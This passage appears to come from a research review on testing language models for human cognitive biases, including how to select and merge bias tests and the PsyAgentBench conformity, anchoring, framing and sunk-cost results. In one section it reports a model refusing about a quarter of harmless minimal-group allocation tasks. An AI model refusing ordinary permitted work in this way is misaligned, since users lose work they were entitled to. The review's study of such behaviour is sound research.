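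This account also predicts that adding something of value can lower a judgement, because it can lower the average. Shoppers offered an average of $33 for 24 intact dishes, while other shoppers offered $23 for a set with the same 24 dishes plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. Shoppers who saw both sets offered more for the larger one. The Linda answer has the same structure, because adding "feminist" improves the average match but reduces the number of women who fit.

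The strength of a sample as evidence can sometimes be calculated exactly. Suppose one urn holds 70% red balls and 30% white, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, returning each ball before drawing the next. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each white ball divides them by 7/3. Three red balls and no white ones give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. Seven red and three white give (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1. The larger sample is stronger evidence, but people find the smaller one more convincing because all of its balls are red.

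The broader theory has an advantage over a list that treats base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and neglect of sample size as unrelated, because it gives a reason to expect the same pattern in judgments about bird rescue, crockery and medical pain. A team still has to decide whether one test can stand in for tests of all these effects.

### Noise in memory

In *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, Hilbert (2012) explains eight biases by assuming only that evidence sometimes gets mixed up between when people take it in and when they give an estimate, without assuming that they use mental shortcuts. The eight include conservatism (estimates that are not extreme enough), overconfidence, and subadditivity (the estimated probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole).

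In the simplest version, a person confuses an event with its opposite a fraction ε of the time. An event with true probability p then receives an average estimate of

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If the noise ε is 0.2, a true 90% becomes 74% and a true 10% becomes 26%. Both estimates move towards the middle, which is conservatism. If a person judges n possible outcomes one at a time, and exactly one of them will happen, the estimates add up to 1 + ε(n − 2). With two outcomes the total is correct at 100%, but with ε at 0.2 it rises to 120% for three outcomes and 180% for six. Hilbert cites an experiment in which the average totals were 120% and 180%. In another, physicians' estimates for four outcomes totalled 164%, which would require a higher ε of 0.32.

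The noise account also offers a different explanation for a bias that looks like prejudice. In a well-known experiment, people read about good and bad acts by members of a larger and a smaller group. The proportion of bad acts was the same in both groups, but people attributed about 6.2 bad acts to the smaller group when the true number was 4. When good acts were the rare ones, people overestimated those too, attributing 6.1 to the smaller group instead of 4. The noise account predicts both results, because noise inflates small numbers regardless of what they count. Many psychologists had instead concluded that rare acts by members of a smaller group are especially memorable.

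If noise is the common cause, anything that adds noise should strengthen all the biases that arise at the same stage. There would be no reason to expect this if each bias had its own cause. Hilbert claims only that noise is sufficient to produce the eight biases, and accepts that shortcuts, emotions or social influence may also contribute. He prefers noise because it is the simpler explanation.

Noise of this kind can't explain every bias. As long as ε is below one half, the formula gives a higher estimate to the more probable event, so it would put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" only if the longer statement were also the noisier one. *Noise and Bias*, the abstract of a March 2026 talk at the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research, takes a middle position in which people sometimes calculate imprecisely and sometimes use a shortcut. If so, a single bias could have two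 causes, even in the same person.

### Prior beliefs that confirm themselves

*Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) traces 17 biases to confirmation bias. In each, people start with one of six basic beliefs, then look for, notice, remember and interpret information in ways that fit it. The table lists some of the biases for each belief.

| Belief | Biases it would help to produce |
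|---|---|
| My experience is a reasonable reference | False consensus; the spotlight effect (overestimating how much other people notice us) |
| I make correct assessments of the world | Bias blind spot; hostile media bias (partisans see a report as slanted towards the other side) |
| I am good | Better-than-average effect; self-serving bias (taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures) |
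| My group is a reasonable reference | In-group projection (seeing one's own group as typical of a larger one) |
| My group is good | In-group bias |
| People's attributes, not context, shape outcomes | Overattribution; outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) |

An interviewer who believes that character explains behaviour asks an irritable job candidate about character, not about whether something happened that morning. The answers seem to confirm that the candidate is difficult, so the interviewer goes on believing that character explains behaviour. On this account, overattribution is one form of confirmation bias, although Knipper and colleagues include both among their eight biases.

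Oeberst and Imhoff predict that biases based on the same belief will correlate more strongly across people than biases based on different beliefs. They also predict that looking for evidence against a belief will weaken every bias that depends on it, and that people will favour a group they do not belong to if they believe that group is good. The usual explanation of in-group bias, that people identify with their own group, does not predict this favouritism towards other groups.

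These are proposals for future studies, and the evidence on the second is ambiguous. Asking people to consider the opposite of what they think reduces confirmation bias, but it also reduces anchoring and hindsight bias, which are not among the 17 biases the theory lists. The theory may cover more biases than those 17, or the instruction may just make people think harder about alternatives.

### Loss aversion, ownership and the status quo

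In 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some participants a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for. Other participants had no mug and chose between receiving a mug and money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so they faced the same choice. The median price was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

Loss aversion can explain both the endowment effect and status quo bias. If a loss weighs about twice as much as a gain, giving up a mug worth $3 feels like losing $6, so the owner asks for about $6, which is the endowment effect. Status quo bias can arise in the same way. Suppose one job pays more, another offers more free time, and the two advantages are equally valuable. Someone in the better-paid job who considers switching gives the lost pay twice the weight of the extra time, and so stays. Someone in the other job would stay for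 the same reason.

If loss aversion causes both the endowment effect and status quo bias, people who are more averse to losses in gambles should show more of both. The endowment effect should also disappear when parting with something does not feel like a loss. In the same series of experiments, people traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as economic theory predicts.

But status quo bias may have other causes, such as wanting to avoid the effort of comparing options. A team that had dropped it as a special case of loss aversion would also have missed the reversed scores that Malberg and colleagues found for it in language models.

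### Do biased people have all the biases?

If two biases share a cause, and the strength of that cause varies from person to person, people who show more of one should show more of the other. In 2015, Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov measured seven biases in 243 students: anchoring, belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable), overconfidence, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect, outcome bias and sunk cost. The group as a whole showed every bias, but the correlations between the biases were all below 0.20.

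Measurement error lowers correlations, so the tests' reliability matters. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and an observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. All the tests except the one for hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. If both reliabilities are 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.20 implies a true one of 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. The two biases would then share only about 8% of their variance, which is hard to reconcile with a single strong cause.

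The conclusion is less secure for anchoring, because Röseler and colleagues found that individual scores are unreliable. If an anchoring test had a reliability of 0.20, the same observed correlation of 0.20 with a test of reliability 0.70 would imply a true correlation of about 0.53. For their 2023 Heuristics-and-Biases Inventory, Vincent Berthet and Vincent de Gardelle found 108 studies that had measured individual differences in 41 biases, and concluded that some well-known effects still lacked a reliable measure.

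Weak correlations also cannot rule out a common cause that is about equally strong in everyone. For example, almost everybody sees the standard visual illusions, so small differences between people would reveal little about what causes them. However, Oeberst and Imhoff expect people to differ in their basic beliefs, so weak correlations would count against their theory. The 2015 study doesn't test that theory directly, because only one of the study's seven biases, outcome bias, is on their list.

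Economists have found more structure. In a project called econographics, Jonathan Chapman, Mark Dean and colleagues measured 21 economic behaviours, including attitudes to risk, time and other people, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Six groups of related behaviours accounted for most of the correlations. Existing theories explained some of these correlations, but each theory the team examined conflicted with others. This suggests that a list of 21 may be too long, but that theory alone is not a reliable way to shorten it.

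Studies disagree on whether the endowment effect is related to loss aversion. In a survey of 3,000 American adults, several of the same economists found that the endowment effect for a lottery ticket was unrelated to loss aversion. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann studied 660 customers of a car manufacturer, using a model car as the item for sale, and found a strong positive relation. The goods, participants and methods all differed, so the relation may hold for some kinds of property but not others. A team therefore cannot assume that a test of one bias will measure the other.

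### Are the broad mechanisms too vague?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that labels such as "representativeness" explain too much. A psychologist can use representativeness to explain why people give base rates too little weight and anchoring to explain why they give them too much, so the two labels together don't predict either result. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) call for replacing such labels with computational models of heuristics. These models specify what information a person looks up, in what order, and when the search ends, so they can be shown to be wrong.

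In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins has little sympathy for Gigerenzer's attempt to discredit the pair's findings, but agrees that many of the heuristics they proposed have weaknesses. Kahneman also accepts that the 1974 article never defined a heuristic, but argues that this did no damage because the article described each of its three heuristics in enough detail.

His better answer is an experiment that measures resemblance separately. Participants read about Tom W., an orderly, unsociable graduate student, and saw a list of nine fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. Tom's description fitted the smaller fields better, so resemblance and estimated size correlated at −0.65. A third group, of graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely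 Tom was to be studying them. The instructions gave this group good reasons to distrust the description, so they should have relied on the size of each field. Instead, their ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance.

Representativeness makes a definite prediction in this experiment, and the prediction could have failed. Attribute substitution in general makes no such prediction. Kahneman says there is no finite list of the attributes people may substitute, so a researcher who sees a strange answer can nearly always think of an easier question that it would answer. The explanation is convincing only if someone has independently measured the answer to the easier question.

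It is also not obvious where to stop merging. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, compare the earlier theory with one by Dan Simon and Stephen Read, in which people adjust both their beliefs and their reading of the evidence until everything fits together. They suggest that confirmation bias may be the special case in which only the reading of the evidence changes. They also warn that psychologists may be using two names for the same process.

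A team that excluded every special case would then have to drop confirmation bias, which is on all seven lists used for language models. Knipper and colleagues' list would also shrink from eight biases to six, because availability and representativeness would merge under attribute substitution, and overattribution and confirmation bias would merge under Oeberst and Imhoff's theory. Knipper and colleagues do not explain why they apply the criterion to the conjunction fallacy and not to these pairs.

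### Why the special case can be the better test

The conjunction fallacy may be a better test of representativeness than the items that Knipper and colleagues use. Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, whatever a model has learned about Linda, bank tellers or feminists. If it gives "bank teller" a probability of 5% and "feminist bank teller" 12%, the researcher can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the true figures.

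Representativeness as a whole has no such norm, because resemblance is often good evidence. Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in smart clothes. They count it as biased to say that the smartly dressed person is the therapist, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be. But suppose that 60% of therapists and 10% of electricians dress smartly for work, and the rest wear overalls. The chance that the therapist is in smart clothes and the electrician in overalls is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the smartly dressed person is the therapist is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, so the answer they count as biased is correct.

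Excluding special cases can remove the most rigorous test of a mechanism and leave a weaker one. The special case may also be the more dependable effect. For example, Kahneman knows of no exceptions to the conjunction error when different people judge the two statements, but he calls the neglect of stated base rates, as in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, fragile.

People make fewer conjunction errors when they can compare the statements directly, so each version should go to a model as a separate request. A team should also write new items, since the Linda problem is probably in most models' training data. The doctors' version is a good template because it combines an exact norm with a high-stakes decision. The team could also ask the model, in further requests, how typical each symptom is of the disease. If the model's probabilities break the conjunction rule and follow its typicality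 ratings, that is good evidence of representativeness. An error that doesn't follow the ratings has some other cause.

### A rule for merging

A team should merge two effects only if they share a cause, correlate across subjects and respond to the same interventions. Each condition makes up for a weakness in the others.

The claim that several biases share a cause needs separate evidence for that cause, such as the separate ratings of resemblance in the Tom W. experiment. A plausible explanation is not enough, because several theories can plausibly explain the same bias.

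Two effects move together when people or models that score high on one also score high on the other. No source gives a threshold, but a correlation of 0.7 after correction for measurement error would mean that the two effects share about half their variance, which seems a reasonable minimum. For models, the team also has to allow for general ability. If more capable models are less biased on both tests, and each test has a correlation of −0.7 with ability, the two tests will have a correlation of 0.49 even if nothing else connects them.

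The intervention should target the supposed cause without affecting unrelated biases. Brief training in the logic of sets has reduced errors on a simple version of the Linda problem, and people use base rates more when told to think like statisticians. To justify merging the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect, researchers would need to show that each method reduces both.

Nobody seems to have applied all three conditions to language models. Bini and colleagues found opposite trends for beliefs and preferences, which is relevant to the second condition. This is a reason to keep those two groups separate, but it provides little evidence about which biases belong together within each group.

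Data for a fuller check already exist, because Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on the same eight biases. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.29 with 45 models, compared with about 0.44 with Malberg and colleagues' twenty. Both thresholds are too low, because models from the same developer are not independent. Scores for some biases also vary too little between models to be informative. Two of Microsoft's models, phi-4 and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, had bias resistance scores of 0.82 and 0.26 for framing, but both scored 0.99 for confirmation bias. When nearly every model passes a test for confirmation bias, the results cannot show whether it correlates with other biases.

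Of the eight biases Knipper and colleagues studied, only overattribution became worse when the prompts contained more detail. This is some evidence against treating overattribution as a form of confirmation bias in these models, although adding detail is an imprecise intervention that was not designed to weaken either bias.

Huang and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether biases share a cause. Their four families of bias responded differently to an instruction against bias, which suggests separate causes. Internal corrections transferred between families, but random ones worked nearly as well, so this is only weak evidence of a common cause. In a related experiment, software trained to recognise biased prompts from one model's internal activity did no better than chance (49.7%) on another model. Two models can show the same bias but represent it differently, so merging two biases may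 be justified for one model but not for another.

The table applies the rule to four possible mergers.

| Possible merger | Shared cause | Move together | Same interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy into representativeness | Strong evidence for personality sketches and medical cases; availability explains some other items | Not established | Not established |
| Overattribution into confirmation bias | Proposed by Oeberst and Imhoff | Predicted by Oeberst and Imhoff | In models, extra detail made only overattribution worse |
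| Endowment effect into loss aversion | Supported by the mug experiment | Studies of people disagree | Not established |
| Status quo bias into loss aversion | Plausible, but other causes may contribute | Not established | Not established |

None of the four meets all three conditions, so a team should report each effect separately. To keep related effects from dominating a model's overall score, it could, for example, average the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect and neglect of sample size into one representativeness score, count that score once, and publish the three results beside it. Readers could then see if a model fails on conjunctions but handles base rates well.

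## Which biases depend on something a language model lacks?

A doctor at the end of a night shift may settle on the first plausible diagnosis because she is exhausted. A language model does not get tired, so a team might leave out biases caused by fatigue. Knipper and colleagues similarly exclude biases "rooted in mechanisms theoretically irrelevant to LLMs", but they do not say which mechanisms they mean.

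The paper they cite, Dror (2020), *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making*, is about forensic experts such as fingerprint examiners. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, classifies the sources of bias in an expert's work but does not rank or select biases. To use the paper as Knipper and colleagues do, a team has to work out which of those sources a model could have.

### Dror's eight sources of bias

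Three of Dror's eight sources of bias come from the case, four from the expert who handles it, and one from human nature. The examples in the table are from *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), which applies the same sources to the whole justice system. The last column is an inference from how language models work.

| Source | How it biases an expert | What a model has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A horrific crime arouses sympathy or anger | Emotional wording in the prompt |
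| Reference materials | An examiner who has seen the suspect's fingerprint looks for its features in the print from the crime scene | The same materials, in the same order, in the prompt |
| Contextual information | An examiner learns that the suspect has a criminal record | The same information in the prompt |
| Base rates | A pathologist who has seen many homicides of one kind expects another | How often things occur together in the training text |
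| Organisational factors | Experts favour the side that hired them | No pay or career, but a prompt can name the client |
| Training and education | Police officers learn to presume that a suspect is guilty | Training data and feedback |
| Personal factors | An expert has political views, or was once the victim of a similar crime | No life history, but opinions learned from text |
| Human nature | People see what they expect to see and want a question settled | An architecture with limits of its own |

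Biases that come from reference materials, contextual information, base rates and training don't depend on anything a language model lacks. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint experts declared a match more often after hearing that a witness had placed the suspect at the scene. A researcher could give a model the same pair of prints with and without the information about the witness.

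Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, which summarizes Dror's 2020 paper, repeats an example from toxicology. A laboratory told that a dead person had a history of heroin use may test only for heroin and similar drugs, and miss another opioid such as fentanyl. A model that chooses the tests could make this mistake without any feelings about the case.

The other four sources depend partly on things a model seems to lack, such as a career, a personal past, anger at a crime or a wish to have a question settled, but a model may have substitutes for these. In one experiment, psychiatrists and psychologists gave offenders higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had. A model earns no fee, but a user can tell it in the prompt which side it works for, and it may then write what an expert for that side would write.

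Dror's list includes neither fatigue nor self-esteem. DiCiro and Sreenivasan advise experts not to make decisions when hungry or tired, but that advice does not come from Dror. Self-esteem is closer to the belief "I am good" in Oeberst and Imhoff's theory. A model that reports on its own work could take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures, whether or not it has self-esteem.

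Psychologists also explain many biases by limited mental capacity. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* describes this view, in which people can process only part of the available information and so rely on simple shortcuts, especially when time is short. One example is the students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers. A model has no such deadline, but it does only a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes. We cannot tell from theory alone whether that limit leads to the same shortcuts.

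It is odd to cite Dror as grounds for exempting machines from bias, because one of the six fallacies in the 2020 paper is the belief that technology eliminates bias, and the 2025 paper extends that warning to AI. A model could still be free of some human biases, but Dror's list does not identify which ones.

### A pattern without its cause

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict. Suppose many of those documents describe managers who keep paying for a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. When a prompt describes a similar project, the most likely continuation may be a decision to keep paying. The managers may have acted out of pride or fear of regret, but the model can learn to predict the same decision from the text alone.

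The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists this as a root cause of cognitive biases in models. It adds that training on human feedback can amplify a bias because the people who rate the answers are biased too.

However, text also contains plenty of advice against throwing good money after bad, and models learn from that too. We therefore cannot use the argument to predict which biases a model will have, only to reject the assumption that a model must lack a bias because it lacks the human cause.

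How much it matters that a model lacks the human cause of a bias depends on what a team wants to conclude. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases in which a model answers by predicting text, although the test assumes a psychological process. For example, a model may agree that it feels anxious in social situations because those words often occur together. Lin also cites a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. By that definition, a team can't claim that a sunk-cost test measures a model's fear of regret without showing that the model has such a fear. The test can still show whether the model keeps funding failing projects, which is what a company that uses the model needs to know.

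The cause matters when the company wants to predict or prevent the bias. If a manager continues a project out of pride, giving the decision to someone who did not approve the project should help. If a model is continuing a familiar pattern of text, the bias may depend on how closely the prompt resembles that text, and a small change in wording could remove it.

### Where models' biases come from

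In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then finetune it, often by instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* examines which stage determines a model's biases.

The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers finetuned each model on each set three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some starting values. They measured the 32 biases in each finetuned model.

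Each model's 32 scores form a list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how far apart any two models were. If pretraining matters more, models that share a pretrained model should be closer together than models that share instruction data. One measure of this is the silhouette score. For each model it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

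| Grouping | Silhouette score from 32 biases | Silhouette score from 6,000 scenario results |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked better on both measures, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned. But all the scores were close to zero. On the 32 biases, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Pretraining therefore explains more of the differences between the models than instruction data does, but neither explains most of them.

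Finetuning still had large effects on some biases. Before finetuning, both models scored close to zero on one test of belief bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). The versions finetuned by their developers scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models still scored above it. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency, which finetuning then brings out.

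The strength of a bias also varied with the random seed, from close to zero with some seeds to much stronger with others. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias in a single finetuned model may therefore be partly due to randomness in training.

These results fit the idea that models pick up biases from text, but they do not prove it. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The models are also small and old, and the experiment did not include the reinforcement learning that developers now use. Huang and colleagues attribute a separate family of biases to that kind of training. Kraishan cites evidence that later training can reduce biases or add them: some biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while instruction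 tuning gave other models biases they had lacked.

The evidence on social stereotypes is more direct. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that they appear very early in pretraining, while a model is learning basic language skills, and change little afterwards. Their strength correlates with how often the stereotyped words occur together in the model's training text. A model can therefore acquire this kind of stereotype from word frequencies alone, even if it cannot hold a grudge. Sunk cost and framing effects involve longer chains of reasoning, so they may not develop in the same way.

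### PsyAgentBench

Models that learn from text have probably also learned about psychologists' experiments. A model that gives a biased answer may be reproducing a result described in its training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) presents PsyAgentBench, a set of tests meant to separate familiarity with an experiment from other causes of bias.

Bose ran each experiment in a named version, where the prompt identified the experiment, and an unnamed version, where the same task appeared as routine work. Each version used either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure, such as made-up commodities in place of familiar quantities. Bose also varied the model's persona. Some prompts described it as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", some as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, and some gave no description.

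These choices produce 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions for each experiment. Bose ran every condition with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items, and released 41,904 trials. Five experiments gave usable results. Bose ran the conformity test on three models, but ran the other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in 2025. The differences between those four effects could therefore be specific to that model.

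The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. The last column gives the human figures that Bose took from earlier studies.

| Effect and measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow the group | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring: shift in the estimate as a share of the gap between anchors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
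| Framing: share choosing the sure option for gains, minus the share for losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost: increase in the share who continue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

**Conformity.** In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another line in length. The answer was obvious, but several actors gave the same wrong answer first, and participants followed them on about 37% of the trials. Bose's version gives the model a transcript in which five scripted participants have already answered wrongly. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In some of these answers, the model stated the correct length and then chose the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines.

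The name may have led the model to reproduce the famous result, but the model could also have treated the word "conformity" in the name as an instruction. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name to separate these explanations. If a line-matching task labelled as an anchoring study produced no conformity, the effect would depend on the name and not just on cues that an experiment was under way.

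The two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, almost never conformed without a persona, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt both named the experiment and included the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group on 46.2% of the textbook trials but only 3.8% of those with invented content. This drop would be expected if the model was recalling the original experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the same change of content reduced conformity only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because the invented task was harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% on it even without a group.

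**Anchoring** depended on the content and almost not at all on the name. gpt-oss-120B gave the same answer to general-knowledge questions whatever the anchor, but it more or less repeated the anchor when asked about invented quantities. That may have been sensible, since it had no other information about them. People usually fall between these two cases, because they know something about a quantity but not its exact value. A better test would use quantities that the model knows only roughly, but Bose has not yet run one.

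**Framing.** When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option in the textbook disease problem 99.4% of the time when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 37.5% of the time when they were described as deaths. Without the name, it chose the sure option nearly every time under both descriptions. That could mean framing has no effect on the model, or that the sure option was too attractive for any description to change the choice. Testing a more attractive gamble would help distinguish these explanations.

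The named effect was larger for invented content than for the textbook problem, so the model was not simply repeating a statistic it had memorised. It may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. But Bose used only one scenario for each kind of content, so the difference could come from the particular scenarios. The sceptical persona reversed the named effect, to −0.32 for the textbook problem and −0.46 for the invented one.

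None of the 12 conditions produced a sunk-cost effect larger than 0.02 in either direction. This is the expected result if the effect requires pride or fear of regret. Bose mentions that interpretation but accepts that the experiment cannot establish it. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

A simpler explanation, though, is that in Bose's scenarios, models are told outright that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective. A model that follows this advice will stop no matter how much it has already spent. Xiao and Yu did find a sunk-cost effect in models that search for documents.

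### Experiments that do not carry over

Bose tried two further experiments that failed for reasons unrelated to the causes of the biases. One tested reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. A scripted partner either did the model an unrequested favour or did not, and then made a burdensome request. Whether or not it had received the favour, the model always agreed when given the agreeable persona and almost never when given the sceptical one, so the experiment was measuring the effect of the persona. Without a persona, the favour increased agreement in one condition and reduced it in another.

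Bose tested a language model for false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The model stated a preference and estimated what percentage of others would agree. Bose compared the estimate with the actual percentage among repeated answers from the same model. But repeated answers from one model are much more uniform than answers from a crowd of people. If the model chooses tea in 80 of 100 answers and estimates each time that 65% of people would choose tea, it seems to underestimate agreement by 15 points, although 65% may be a good estimate for people. In Bose's results, the model appeared to underestimate agreement in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, which is the reverse of the human bias.

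False consensus was one of the strongest effects in Many Labs 2. This experiment's failure to reproduce it does not show that models lack the bias, because the calculation needs a population, which the experiment did not have. Comparing the models' estimates with a survey of people would solve that problem.

The same uniformity affects the statistics of other tests. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating repeated answers from a model as independent participants. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If a team collects m answers to each item, and the answers to an item have a correlation of r, then

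effective number of answers = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If a model answers each of 20 items 100 times, and answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.9, the 2,000 answers give about as much information as 22 independent ones. A team that reported them as 2,000 participants would greatly overstate its certainty.

Refusals distorted another of the five completed experiments. In studies of minimal groups, researchers sort people into groups by something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer, and people still give more to their own group. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between such groups. Without a persona, it refused 23.8% of the named textbook requests, compared with 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the sceptical one.

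Bose could calculate favouritism only from the requests that the model accepted. Suppose the model accepts 76 requests out of 100, with an average favouritism of 0.22. The overall average would be 0.17 if it would have shown no favouritism in the other 24, and 0.31 if it would have averaged 0.60 in them. The accepted answers don't show which is closer to the truth. At first, Bose's software hid this problem by counting the refusals as unreadable answers, because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes. A team that sees missing answers in a test about social groups should read them before discarding them.

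Small changes in wording can also make a test designed for people unreliable for models. Lin's workflow paper cites a study in which GPT-4 passed 97.5% of the items in one version of a test about other people's beliefs, but none when the researchers put an object on a box instead of in it. Lin therefore recommends checking that a test works the same way for people and models before comparing their scores. For example, the same three-point shift on a seven-point scale could reflect a change of preference in people but a reaction to formatting in a model.

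### The best-known effects

It is hard to find biases that replicate well in people and are also unfamiliar to a model. An effect becomes well established because many researchers study it, and their articles, textbooks and lectures then become training data. A team that keeps only the effects that replicate most reliably in people will therefore tend to choose the ones that training data covers most.

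*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions accurately, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The paper did not test bias experiments, but famous ones are at least as easy to find in print.

Familiarity with a test can raise or lower a model's bias score. A model may give the published human answer, as gpt-oss-120B seems to have done in the named Asch test. It may also recognise a famous problem and answer it correctly, but make the error it tests for in an ordinary business decision. A model's score on the Linda problem could therefore overstate or understate its bias.

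A team can test an effect without its famous items by writing new scenarios that follow the same paradigm and leave out every psychological term. Bose's results support both changes. Removing the effect's name eliminated conformity and framing in gpt-oss-120B, and changing the content revealed how strongly the model relied on anchors.

These remedies have limits:

- New content may still be in the training data. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the data of fully open models, but most commercial developers do not publish theirs. For those models, researchers can only choose material that is very unlikely to be there, or use indirect checks that may miss it.
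- A model may recognise the structure of an experiment without its name or its usual content. Two descriptions of one gamble, with lives gained in one and lost in the other, look like a framing test whatever the story.
- Invented content changes the task. It removed all of the model's knowledge in the anchoring test and made the conformity test harder for the Llama models.
- The human results come from the old items. Bose compares invented tasks with figures from the original studies, but people might answer the invented versions differently.
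- New items do not stay new. Malberg and colleagues published their tests in 2024, so later models may have trained on them.

Running the new items on people too would supply the missing human results, and keeping some items private would slow their spread. Reporting the score with and without the experiment's name also helps. If a bias appears only with the name, a company can learn little from it about how the model will behave at work, where prompts don't name an experiment.

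### Missing causes and missing outcomes

Excluding a bias on theory alone risks missing an effect that testing would find. Knipper and colleagues tested interpretation bias, which comes from research on anxiety, although a strict reading of their own criterion would exclude it because nobody has established that models feel anxious. Microsoft's phi-4 gave the biased answer to about 38% of the prompts, a higher rate than for five of the other seven biases. The test items may be flawed, but a lack of anxiety, if models do lack it, did not prevent these answers. Excluding the planning fallacy because a model has no deadlines of its own would likewise have missed the increase that Weerasekara and colleagues found in all eight of their models.

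The theoretical case for excluding a bias is stronger when a model lacks the outcome that the bias affects. The placebo effect is a change in a patient's symptoms, and a model has no symptoms. Malberg and colleagues were right to drop it, although a separate test could measure whether a model overestimates the benefit of a placebo for patients. The sunk cost fallacy can still be tested, because a model can recommend that a company continue or abandon a project whether or not the model feels regret.

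When a model could show a bias but may lack what causes it in people, a small pilot is more informative than an argument. A team could write a handful of scenarios that have new content and don't name the bias, check that they produce the bias in people, and run them on several models. The team should avoid scenarios with one overwhelmingly attractive answer, like those in Bose's sunk-cost test. The pilot would take far less work than writing a full set of templates for the bias.

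A pilot that finds no sign of a bias doesn't rule it out. Bose's 120 unnamed conformity trials produced no conforming answers, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%, and that limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. A rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong decisions in 10,000, so a team testing a model to make that many decisions would need more trials before dropping the bias from its tests.

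## Is the chosen effect clearly an error?

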